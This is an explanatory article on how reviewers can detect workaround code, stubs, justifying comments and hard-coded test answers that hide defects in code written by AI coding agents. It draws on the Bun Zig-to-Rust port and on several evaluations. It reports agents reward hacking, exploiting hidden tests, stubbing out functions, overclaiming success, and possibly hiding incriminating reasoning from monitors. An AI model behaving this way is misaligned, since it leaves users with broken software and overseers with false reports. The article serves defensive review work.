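# How to spot workaround code that hides a defect in AI-written software

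## What workaround code is and why coding agents write it

Workaround code avoids a failure without repairing the fault that causes it. Programmers have always written it, often for good reasons, and coding agents write it too. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its own code, usually until a set of automated tests passes. When an agent presents a workaround as a repair, the failure goes away but the fault stays in the program, where it may cause another failure months later on an input that nobody tried.

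A *defect* is a fault in the code that makes it behave differently from what the task requires. The *root cause* of a failure is where and why it arises in the code, which can be far from where the failure appears. Reviewers mostly read a *diff*, the list of lines a change adds and removes. A *signal* is a visible feature of a change that makes a hidden defect more likely but doesn't prove there is one.

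### A parser that ignores its locale

An imaginary invoicing program has a function, `parse_amount(text, locale)`, that converts a typed amount into a number. The locale is a code for a language and country, such as `en_US` or `de_DE`. It matters because Americans write 1,234.50 where Germans write 1.234,50.

```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The function doesn't use `locale`. It deletes the commas and converts the rest to a number, which works for American input. On the German "1.234,50" it deletes the decimal comma, leaves "1.23450", and returns 1.2345 instead of 1234.50. No error appears, so a customer who owes 1,234.50 euros gets a bill for 1.23.

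The correct repair reads the separators from the locale:

```python
SEPARATORS = {              # locale: (thousands, decimal)
    "en_US": (",", "."),
    "de_DE": (".", ","),
}

def parse_amount(text, locale):
    thousands, decimal = SEPARATORS[locale]
    return float(text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, "."))
```

For German input the function now removes the dot, turns the comma into a dot and converts "1234.50". A locale that is missing from the table stops the program with an error, which is much better than a plausible wrong number. (A real program would take the table from a maintained library, but the logic would be the same.)

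Now suppose a coding agent receives the complaint in the form "German invoices show the wrong total", along with one failing test. The test calls another function, `invoice_amount`, with "1.234,50" and expects 1234.50. The wrong number shows up in `invoice_amount`, so the agent makes its change there:

```python
def invoice_amount(text, locale):
    amount = parse_amount(text, locale)
    if locale == "de_DE":
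        amount *= 1000
    return amount
```

The test passes, and the patch gives the right answer for any German amount between one thousand and one million, as long as the customer typed the thousands dot. Somebody who tries two or three large invoices by hand will probably be satisfied. But an invoice for 12,50 comes out as 1,250,000, and an invoice above a million causes a crash because two dots remain in the text. Every other part of the program that calls `parse_amount` still gets 1.2345.

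The patch contains a *special-case branch*, a condition that treats particular inputs differently from the general rule. Reviewers can also look for four other signals. A *justifying comment* argues that doubtful code is acceptable, whereas an ordinary comment states a fact the reader needs. A *fallback* is a second, usually simpler code path that runs when the intended one fails. A *stub* has the right name and form for a function but does not do the work. A *tailored test* is written or changed so that the existing code passes, whether or not the code is correct.

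### When a workaround is legitimate

Suppose instead that `parse_amount` took its separators from a third-party library, and that the library had the wrong entry for Switzerland. The root cause would be in code that the invoicing team does not own. The team could override that entry, link to the library's bug report in a comment, and note which release will make the override unnecessary. The override is a workaround, but it is also good engineering, because the program does what the task requires and the next person to read the file can see why the override exists and when to delete it.

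The multiplication by 1000 fails on both counts, because the behaviour is still wrong and nothing in the diff shows this. There are also cases in between. If the agent had written the same patch but reported that large German invoices now come out right, that small ones do not, and that `parse_amount` still ignores its locale, the defect would remain, but the person in charge would know about it and could decide whether to ship. Whether a workaround *hides* a defect therefore depends partly on the code and partly on what the agent discloses about it, in comments or in its closing message. Some of the measurements below concern only the disclosure.

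### What the tests leave unchecked

This is possible because a test suite checks only a sample of possible inputs. In the example, the program should read amounts in the customer's own format, which covers an unlimited number of inputs, but the test checks only one. Code that gives the right answer for that input will pass, whatever it does with the others.

The gap has a simple formal statement. Write $B(T)$ for the behaviour that the tests pin down and $B(P)$ for the behaviour that the task requires. In a well-formed task

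$$B(T) \subseteq B(P),$$

and a passing solution has shown itself correct only on $B(T)$. Its defects, if it has any, lie in the remainder, $B(P) \setminus B(T)$. That remainder can be large even in professionally built benchmarks: Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, from whom this notation comes, found that 34.4% of 4,487 agent solutions that had passed their benchmark's tests violated a requirement of the task.

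An agent can read or run *visible tests* while it works, but *held-out tests* are kept from it. One held-out test on "12,50" would have exposed the patch. In an ordinary project, however, the tests are in the same repository as the code, so the agent can see all of them.

An agent can end up in the gap through oversight, because it never considered small amounts, or through *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of success, such as a test suite, without doing the task it was meant to measure. Both can produce identical code, so nobody could tell from the three lines above whether the agent misunderstood the problem or settled for passing the test. The distinction makes no difference to the customer with the million-euro invoice, but it matters for explaining why agents write such code.

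### Proposed causes

Training is the best-supported explanation for why coding agents write workaround code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many coding tasks, an automatic scorer (often a test suite) grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer runs only the one German test, the multiplication and the separator table get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the table. The multiplication may well be easier for the model to find.

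MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested this by giving a pretrained model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies, through synthetic documents or its prompt, and then training it on a selection of the coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to reward hack, which the researchers call unsurprising. This shows that training on realistic coding tasks can produce the behaviour. Because the researchers supplied knowledge of the hacks, the experiment does not show how often a model would find them unaided, or what share of the workarounds in released products comes from training. Developers also train models not to cheat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, the company's training penalises cheating where it arises.

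Another proposed cause is the instruction itself. A user who types "make the failing test pass" has literally asked for what the multiplication delivers. OpenAI similarly attributes coding misbehaviour in general to a mix of overeagerness to finish and too permissive a reading of the user's instructions. The model treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. This is an informed interpretation of the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they write before they answer, rather than an experimental result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, also writes in its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

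Anthropic gives its models coding problems that are impossible to solve and counts how often they hack their way to an apparent solution. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the company's April 2026 results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did so 37.5% of the time with no special prompt and 20.0% of the time with a prompt against hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.0% of the time without the prompt and 37.5% with it. Wording does seem to affect the rate, but a model that cheats on a fifth of impossible problems after being told not to is hardly just taking its instructions too literally. The prompt also doesn't reliably reduce hacking. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate was 24.0% without the prompt and 31.6% with it.

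The remaining reason is effort. The separator table took only a few lines because the example is tiny. In a real program, the root cause may be in a module that dozens of others depend on, and patching the code where the failure appears is much less work. The most direct evidence for this is anecdotal. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes an academic's experience building a Python analysis tool, mainly with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5. When asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could often find it, but would then say that fixing it was a lot of work and that it preferred the simplest fix further downstream. The resulting fixes handled the particular failing cases and little else. In one instance, the agent had to distinguish variables from theorem names. It recognized that its text patterns were inadequate, but kept adding rules of thumb, such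 as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable.

In the same account, the agents implemented a better design efficiently once the academic had sketched it, which is evidence against a simple lack of ability. The academic guesses that models pick up a habit of "pragmatic patching" from the code they learn from, much of which people wrote under deadlines and with unclear specifications. The account is one person's experience with models that have since been replaced. An agent's statement that a repair is too much work is also text that the model generated, and it may not reflect what drove the choice.

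Results on long tasks fit the effort explanation but don't confirm it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, including searches for hidden test cases. Honest work takes the most effort on long tasks, but agents also have the most time to come across an exploit, so either could explain the figure. The causes probably combine, so a model whose training rewarded passing tests will be more likely to choose a quick patch when the proper repair takes a lot of work and the instruction mentions only the test.

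### How often current models do it

The published rates measure things that overlap with hidden defects in ordinary code, sometimes only slightly, so none of them is the share of AI-written changes that conceal a bug.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is counted. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating here as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

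METR's standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long, from the same runs of the same model. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

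OpenAI's numbers come from two quite different exercises. Its coding-deception test counts misleading statements in the agent's final message, such as falsely claiming to have completed or verified something. The test covers only disclosure, so an agent could write a bad workaround, describe it honestly, and do well. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times that of GPT-6 Astra, and in a slightly updated version of the test it was nearly eight times that of the newer GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI picked the tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in normal use.

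The other exercise is closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write it again with simulated tools. A monitoring model graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Level 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. A workaround that the agent presents as a repair would more likely fall under level 1 or 2, because OpenAI's examples of minor misbehaviour, which are overstated confidence and overclaimed success, seem to belong there. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at those levels for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures combine reward hacking with other categories, such as leaking data, so they don't measure how often the models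 write workarounds.

The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this cheating as including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The rate therefore covers some bad behaviour that has little to do with workaround code. For example, one agent, asked to free space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was still using.

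Rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own listing gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, far below Flash, so the developer's name alone is a poor guide to a model's rate. With only 25 scenarios, small differences near the top of the ranking probably mean little, but the difference between 4% and 60% is surely meaningful.

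METR (2026) tested before release whether Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, and its summary expressly excludes alignment properties, so METR's involvement should not reassure anyone about workaround code. Anthropic extended its own alignment tests to impossible tasks for this release, but acknowledges in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing still has limits.

Most of these comparisons suggest that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less than their predecessors, but every rate counts only detected cheating. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulated Codex tasks by reading the chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. That could explain some of the drop in flags. OpenAI's tests of actions, which do not depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, also favour Astra,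 so at least some of the improvement is probably real. METR warned in June that if future models show far fewer of these tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

### What a rate means for a reviewer

How common hidden defects are also determines how much a warning is worth. The *base rate* is the share of all changes that are defective. A reviewer may be a person or a *model reviewer*, a language model that reads a change and judges it (papers also use "LLM judge" or "monitor"). Its *recall* is the share of defective changes that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Sound code that it flags is a *false positive*; defective code that it lets through is a *false negative*. With recall $r$, base rate $b$, and a share $f$ of sound changes that the reviewer flags wrongly,

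$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

A reviewer's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common defects are, even if its ability to detect them stays the same. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 34% of 1,000 changes were defective, about the rate Yao and colleagues found among benchmark solutions that had passed, it would flag 272 of the 340 defective changes and 66 of the 660 sound ones, for a precision of about 80%. If only 2% were defective, it would flag 16 of the 20 defective changes and 98 of the 980 sound ones, and its precision would drop to 14%.

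## Comments that defend the code

A reviewer who can't study every change closely can start with comments that justify the code, because they are easy to find and usually sit right beside the doubtful part. In May 2026, a developer who was using Claude to translate about half a million lines of code made such comments a formal ground for rejecting a change, and he reported that the rule worked.

### The Bun port

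The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory-handling mistakes behind Bun's crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He asked for a mechanical translation that would change the program's behaviour as little as possible. He could check the result with Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so works whatever language Bun is written in.

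At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy made each change, two more reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the diff but not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The first draft covered all 1,448 files, and none of it worked. Sumner then set the agents to fixing roughly 16,000 compiler errors. Claude took the goal of getting everything to compile too literally and replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, which compile but do nothing. It also began adding what Sumner calls "suspiciously long explanatory comments" about its workarounds. He responded by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needs a paragraph to justify it, because "the code is wrong". He writes that "these things stopped happening" a few hours after that one edit to the prompt.

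### How far to trust the claim

This is one person's report. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes the model he used and bought Bun in December 2025. He gives no count of stubs or long comments before or after the edit, and he did no comparison run without the rule. Still, he was reading the agents' output himself and needed the code to work, so his impression deserves some weight.

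The timing suggests that stubs would have become rarer anyway as the compiler errors ran out. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that the agents fixed these errors from about midnight until 11:30 in the morning, so "a few hours" is a good part of that stage.

A more basic problem with using comments as the measure is that the easiest way to comply with Sumner's rule is to keep the workaround and leave out the paragraph. The multiplication by 1000 in the invoicing example had no comment, so it would have passed. If agents respond to the rule by writing fewer comments, the code will look better to a reviewer even though it has just as many workarounds, and they will be harder to find. Sumner did tell the reviewers to have the code fixed, and some of it surely was, but his report doesn't distinguish those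 fixes from workarounds left in place without a comment.

The evidence on stubs is better. A function that does nothing will fail any test that needs its result, and Sumner reports that the whole suite passed before he merged the port, with no test skipped or deleted. On each of the three platforms he lists, that meant more than a million assertions. The GitHub user michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, also searched the merged code for a marker that the agents used for unfinished functions and found none left. (The analysis is partly the work of AI agents, and michaellady has already had to correct one of its main findings, so its counts call for some caution.)

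The comments are harder to assess. A line count in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* lists 116,293 lines of comments and 732,281 lines of code for the Rust port, and 59,118 lines of comments and 574,563 lines of code for the Zig original. That is about 16 comment lines per 100 lines of code in Rust and about 10 in Zig. But the count includes every comment, and the project's own instructions required many short ones, so it doesn't show how many defended a workaround.

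### A stand-in that stayed

One workaround that the rule missed reached the merged code. Bun keeps long filenames in a shared list, and when the list is full it puts further names into overflow blocks. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The port had this instead:

```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

The comment above this line called the number a "nonzero stand-in until Phase B", when the agents were to supply the real value. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 usable overflow blocks. On that reading the limit was originally

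$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 2{,}048 = 8{,}394{,}752$$

filenames, and in the port it fell to

$$8{,}192 + 4{,}095 \times 64 = 270{,}272.$$

Real projects hit the lower limit, which also triggered an old off-by-one error, and Bun crashed. In the Zig version, triggering that error would have taken more than eight million filenames. The crash was one of 19 known regressions from the port, all of which Sumner says the team has fixed.

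The comment described 64 as a temporary value, without defending it, and named Phase B, when the agents had to make the drafts compile, as the time to replace it. The part that Sumner quotes is only two lines long, so a reviewer looking for paragraph-long comments would have had no reason to stop there. *Bun Is Being Ported From Zig to Rust* (2026) explains that the guide for the port told agents to leave a marked note wherever they were unsure, so that a later agent could search for the notes and deal with them. The 64 was still there after Phase B, and the test suite passed, presumably because no test used enough filenames to expose the defect.

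Instructions to agents can lapse in this way when nothing enforces them. The same guide required a short status note at the end of every translated file, but michaellady found the note in just 1 of 1,448 files after the merge. The agents' prompts mentioned the requirement, but no automatic check tested for it. A clean-up before the merge may have removed some of the notes, so the count doesn't prove that the agents ignored the instruction. Sumner saw his rule working one morning, but the low count is still a reason not to assume that it held for the whole project.

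Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. An agent can miss the difference and have no workaround to explain in a comment, so even a perfectly enforced rule about comments would not have caught these regressions.

### Why the comment isn't evidence for the code

When a colleague writes "the library gets this wrong, see bug 318", she is reporting something she found out. A comment that a model generates along with the code may not be based on any such finding. *Defensive-choice-with-justifying-comment*, a note in a catalogue of defects in AI-generated code, explains that the model produces the doubtful choice and the reason for it in the same step or in neighbouring steps, from the same context. If the model is wrong about a database, the error will affect both the code and the comment, so their agreement is very weak evidence that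 either is correct.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $S$ mean that the code is sound, $D$ that it is defective, and $c$ that it comes with a confident justification. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid c)}{P(D \mid c)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(c \mid S)}{P(c \mid D)}.$$

The last fraction compares how often such a comment accompanies sound code with how often it accompanies defective code. If a model writes these comments as often for its mistakes as for necessary workarounds, the fraction is 1 and the comment shouldn't change how doubtful the reader is. If the comments are more common with defective code, the fraction is below 1 and the comment should make the reader more doubtful. Sumner's rule assumes that the fraction is below 1.

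The catalogue's examples come from real projects. In one example, a test waits half a second before its next step, with the comment "hope discovery completes". In another, the code that starts an agent's memory system discards every error, with the comment "Memory is optional". Memory may be optional for a user who never set it up, but discarding every error also hides the failure from a user who did.

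A third project stores text in a TAG field, which matches whole labels, instead of a TEXT field, which allows searches for words within a passage. The comment gives compatibility with Valkey, a database, as the reason. According to the catalogue, Valkey does support TEXT, so the reason is false. The catalogue also uses the case to show that such a comment may be true when written and become false when the database adds the feature.

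The Bun port had a smaller example of the same problem. Zig programmers can mark an error as unreachable, meaning that it can never occur. The port translated these marks as `.expect("unreachable")`, which crashes the program if the error does occur. An internal audit, which michaellady recovered after the team had deleted it, found a text-conversion function that could never fail in Zig but could fail in Rust. As a result, the label "unreachable" was no longer true at about ten places in the Windows code. Michaellady did not check in detail but thinks the team probably fixed these cases before the merge.

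The catalogue also includes a legitimate case. A project called ProjectScylla keeps files open without the usual Python construct that closes them automatically. A comment suppresses the style checker's warning and explains that the program has to keep writing to the files. The explanation is true and the choice is defensible, but the files stay open if the project's own clean-up code fails, so even a true comment can leave a reviewer something to check.

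These are illustrations, and the catalogue doesn't count how many justifying comments turn out to be true. Its explanation is also a little too strong for coding agents, which can read documentation and run commands before they write anything. An agent that has just seen Valkey reject a TEXT field has evidence for its comment, but unless it records the version and the error message, the comment will look the same as one the model made up.

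Sumner withheld the first copy's reasoning from his reviewers to keep their judgement independent. A comment that defends the code puts some of that reasoning back into the diff, where it may sway a model reviewer.

### Checking the claim

Suppose the coding agent had repaired `parse_amount` like this:

```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):
    # Our customers all write amounts the European way, so a comma
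    # always marks the decimals. No customer sends US amounts, which
    # makes it safe to ignore the locale here.
    if "," in text:
        text = text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ".")
    return float(text)
```

Whenever the function finds a comma, it treats the separators as swapped. This is much better than multiplying by 1000, because "1.234,50" gives 1234.50, "12,50" gives 12.50, and amounts above a million work as well. But on the American "1,234.50" the function deletes the dot, turns the comma into a dot and returns 1.2345. The bug now affects American customers instead of German ones, and the comment gives a reason not to worry about it.

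The reviewer should first restate the comment as a factual claim that could be false. For example, "Safe to ignore the locale" is a verdict that depends on the claim "No customer sends US amounts."

The next step is to check the claim against a source the agent didn't write, in this case the customer records. A single American customer would disprove it. The `locale` argument is also a hint that the claim is wrong, because a function that received only European amounts would hardly need one. Claims about outside software can be checked against the documentation or bug tracker for the version the project has installed.

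Finally, the reviewer can write a test that would fail if the claim were false:

```python
def test_no_us_customers():
    assert all(c.locale != "en_US" for c in load_customers())

def test_us_amount():
    assert parse_amount("1,234.50", "en_US") == 1234.50
```

`test_no_us_customers` checks the claim itself and should run against the real customer list, because sample data would prove nothing. `test_us_amount` fails immediately, whether or not there are any American customers, and shows that if the claim is false, somebody gets a bill for 1.23. If the claim is true, the team could keep the short function but make it stop with an error for any locale outside Europe. The first American customer would then cause an error message instead of a wrong invoice, even if nobody remembered the comment.

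Even if a comment's claim is true, the code may still be wrong. A German customer who types "1.234" means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four euros, but the function returns 1.234 because the text has no comma. A reviewer who checked only the comment's claim about American customers would miss this error.

The other comments can go through the same steps.

| Comment | Claim to look up | Test that fails if the claim is false |
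|---|---|---|
| "hope discovery completes" | Discovery takes less than half a second | Run discovery on a slow, heavily loaded machine and require it to finish in time |
| "Memory is optional" | A failure to start the memory does no harm | Switch the memory on, make it fail, and require the features that use it to work |
| TAG for "Valkey compatibility" | The installed version has no TEXT fields | Try to create a TEXT field and require an error |
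| "stand-in until Phase B" | Phase B replaces the 64 | After Phase B, require the value to be 2,048 |

Searching comments for "hope", "should" and "to be safe" makes workarounds quicker to find. The catalogue recommends treating these words as admissions of uncertainty, and changing the code to remove the uncertainty instead of explaining it further. For example, the test whose comment expresses hope that discovery completes could wait for a message that discovery has finished.

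The Bun audit also shows why looking up a comment's claim isn't always enough. In one function, a comment correctly warned that a flag could change while another piece of code ran, and the source code read the flag a second time. But the compiler removed the second read, because the way the Rust code passed the object around let it assume that nothing else would modify the object. The source code looked right, and the defect was visible only in the compiled program. The audit confirmed 23 places where the compiled program kept using an old value like this.

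### Comments that admit a problem

Some comments admit a problem instead of defending it. Researchers call a problem admitted this way *self-admitted technical debt*. Technical debt is a shortcut that saves work now but creates more work later, and developers often admit to it with a marker such as TODO or FIXME.

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for such admissions about AI-generated code. They collected 6,540 distinct comments mentioning AI tools from public Python and JavaScript projects, covering November 2022 to July 2025, and kept those with one of four standard markers. After they removed false matches by hand, 81 comments remained. Of these, 33 concerned design debt, which includes temporary workarounds and misplaced or badly structured code. Another 17 concerned unfinished features, 17 missing tests, 11 known defects and 3 documentation.

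In 34 of the 81 comments, developers were unsure about the AI's code but didn't identify anything wrong with it. One wrote of a function Copilot suggested, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). In another 22, developers blamed the AI for an actual problem, such as code that didn't work or unneeded methods.

This study searched for phrases like "generated by ChatGPT", which people mostly write about a tool's code and agents rarely write about their own. It also required a marker, so "Memory is optional" would not have matched. It was therefore not a study of comments that justify code. An admission is easier for a reviewer to use than a defence because it points to the weak spot without arguing that the spot is fine.

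This study can't show whether such comments predict defects, because Al Mujahid and Imran had no comparison group of code without the comments and did not follow the code to see whether it later failed. They cite a 2024 study by Rantala, Mäntylä and Lenarduzzi. According to its title, that study found a significant relationship, but limited overlap, between such comments and the warnings of automatic code checkers. This is at best indirect evidence, because a checker's warning isn't a defect.

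A proper test would need two rates: how often the comment appears in defective changes, and how often it appears in sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of changes are defective and that a justifying comment appears in 30% of the defective changes and 5% of the sound ones. The comment's precision as a warning is then

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = 40\%.$$

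A flagged change would then be four times as likely to be defective as the average change, so the comment would be a useful reason to look closer. But 60% of flagged changes would be sound, and 70% of defective changes would have no such comment. The test would also have to compare changes of similar difficulty, because hard problems lead to both long explanations and mistakes. Otherwise, the comments could appear to predict defects when difficulty explains both.

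### Requiring a reason or rejecting it

Other developers want agents to explain their workarounds more. *HACKS.md*, a programmer's blog post, says the most valuable comments in any codebase explain why some code is strange, for instance because a library has a bug or a cleaner attempt failed. The programmer complains that language models delete these comments, add their own hacks without explanation and fill the file with comments on what is obvious from the code. The post tells coding agents that if a workaround is necessary, they must leave a comment that begins with "NB;" and explains why, and must not remove such a comment until they have confirmed that it no longer applies.

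This looks like the opposite of Sumner's rule. Sumner found that agents explained their workarounds too much, while the blogger found that they explained them too little. Both may be right, since each is describing his own experience on a different project and probably with a different model.

The Bun port's guide required agents to give a written reason for every unresolved doubt and every `unsafe` block, a section of Rust that can do things the compiler can't check for memory safety. Gergely quotes a further instruction to leave a short note wherever an agent had rearranged code to satisfy the compiler, so that the change wouldn't confuse later readers of the diff. Sumner evidently accepted written reasons but objected to code that needed a whole paragraph of them.

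Length is a crude way to draw that line. "Hope discovery completes" is three words long and describes a bad test, while a comment about a real library bug may need a paragraph to list the affected versions, what the team tried and where the bug report is. Whether a reader can check what the comment states matters more. The catalogue draws nearly the same distinction when it accepts comments that describe a non-obvious constraint and treats comments that defend a choice as suspect.

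The override for Switzerland from the invoicing example could satisfy both rules:

```python
# NB; numberlib 4.2 has the wrong separators for de_CH (its issue 318).
# Delete this entry after upgrading to 4.3.
SEPARATORS["de_CH"] = ("'", ".")
```

The library in this example is imaginary, but anyone could check a comment like this one. To write the same sort of comment above `amount *= 1000`, the agent would have had to name a constraint that made the multiplication necessary, and there isn't one. The multiplication is there because `parse_amount` ignores its locale, and a comment that stated this would make the correct repair obvious.

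Developers also need to enforce the condition for removing a workaround, as the stand-in of 64 showed. A test can check that the library still returns the wrong separator for Switzerland. When the library's developers fix the bug, the test fails, prompting somebody to delete the override. In the Bun port, searching the code for "until Phase B" at the end of Phase B would have found the 64.

A team could therefore require a checkable reason for every workaround and reject any that is supported only by an argument. An agent could no longer comply by deleting the comment, because an unexplained workaround would also break the rule. To enforce the rule, however, the team would have to recognise workarounds from the code alone.

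## Special-case branches and hard-coded answers

Some workarounds are recognisable from the code alone because a value from a test turns up in the program. Suppose the agent had dealt with the German invoice like this:

```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):
    if text == "1.234,50":
        return 1234.50
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The failing test now passes, but every other German amount is as wrong as before. A reviewer who has just read the test will spot this quickly. It is easier to miss when the diff is several hundred lines long and the test is in another file. Most special cases are also less obvious than this one.

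### Four forms

The function above contains a *branch keyed to a tested input*. Its condition matches something a test uses, and every other input falls through to a general rule that is still wrong. In a more blatant variant, the code checks whether a test is running at all, for instance by looking for an environment variable that the test software sets. Yao and colleagues warn of this variant in the instructions for TestJack, their system in which a language model audits solutions that have passed a benchmark's tests. Agents do write hard-coded solutions when they can. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes it easy to hard-code the test cases, both Codex and Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking.

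A *stored expected answer* is a result written into the code that the program should have computed. Yao and colleagues found one in GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to a task for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The task involved moving readers' notes on a book to another catalogue entry. If a note conflicted with one already there, the program had to keep both, move whatever else it could, and report the number of conflicts. The benchmark's test has exactly one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's code abandons the whole move when it meets a conflict and reports the number 1, however many there are.

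A *method that works only on the tested range* has no telltale condition or copied value. In another task from the same audit, an agent had to write code that assigns new values to selected positions in a list, including in reverse order. The agent's code wrote the new values into the original list one at a time, which works if they come from a separate list, as they did in every official test. But if a programmer assigns the list [1, 2, 3] to itself in reverse, the code overwrites the 3 with a 1 before copying the 3, and the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The auditors count this as an overlooked case rather than reward hacking, and plenty of human programmers have made the same mistake.

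Speed can also depend on the tested range. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had a language model write a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, and compared it with a very fast existing one. Even after the model was told that a held-out set of benchmarks existed, its engine was about 2.4 times slower than the existing one on that set, and 4 times slower on the benchmarks Luu thought mattered.

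Finally, an agent can add a *guard* where the failure appears instead of fixing the code that causes it. A guard is a check that stops or changes the program's behaviour just before something goes wrong.

The forms overlap. The multiplication by 1000 is a branch for one locale, gives the right answer only for amounts between a thousand and a million, and corrects the number in `invoice_amount` although the fault is in `parse_amount`. Telling the forms apart is still useful because the checks that catch one can miss another.

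### Searching for copied values

The TestJack instructions include a mechanical check for copied answers. The auditor collects the *literals* in the diff (the numbers and strings written out in the code), searches the tests for the same literals, and judges each match by hand. Zero, the empty string and standard error messages are usually harmless, unlike exact expected outputs and values found only in the test data.

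For Python code, a short script can do everything except the judging:

```python
import ast

COMMON = {"0", "1", "''", "None", "True", "False"}

def literals(source):
    return {repr(node.value) for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
            if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}

def suspects(before, after, tests):
    added = literals(after) - literals(before)
    return (added & literals(tests)) - COMMON
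```

The function takes the program's text before and after the change, along with the text of the tests. For the branch above, it returns "1.234,50" and 1234.5. A general amount parser doesn't need to contain either value.

The next step is to change the special-cased input slightly and run the code again. "2.345,60" has the same format as the tested amount, so a correct parser will return 2345.60. The function with the branch deletes the comma and returns 2.3456. This check also works when the agent has disguised the copied value. If the agent wrote `2469 / 2` instead of 1234.50, the script would miss the answer, but the function would still return 2.3456 for "2.345,60".

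The multiplication by 1000 is harder to catch because the only literal it shares with the test is `de_DE`, which the correct repair also contains. It also gives the right result for "2.345,60".

| German input | Correct amount | Branch for "1.234,50" | Multiplication by 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1.234,50" | 1234.50 | 1234.50 | 1234.50 |
| "2.345,60" | 2345.60 | 2.3456 | 2345.60 |
| "12,50" | 12.50 | 1250 | 1,250,000 |
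| "1.234.567,89" | 1234567.89 | crash | crash |

Changing the digits exposes a branch that matches one exact string. To expose the multiplication, the reviewer has to change the form of the input, by leaving out the thousands dot or adding a second one. A reviewer with time for only one extra input should try "12,50" rather than "2.345,60", because it exposes both patches.

The script would also miss the Open Library solution, because the number stored there is 1, which is on the list of common constants the script ignores. Removing 1 from the list would produce many false positives. Changing the input works well here, because the code should report 2 when a test has two conflicts, but it still reports 1.

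Even then, the reviewer has to be sure what the right answer is. The task description gives an example of a conflict that records "one failure" and asks that notes stay completely unchanged in a conflict. Yao and colleagues concede that a reader could take this as permission to cancel the whole move, and that the 1 is not proof of deliberate gaming. They base their verdict on two other tests. The first includes a conflicting note and a second note that could move without trouble, and the agent's code fails to move the second note. The other test calls an inner function directly and shows that it still deletes a conflicting note.

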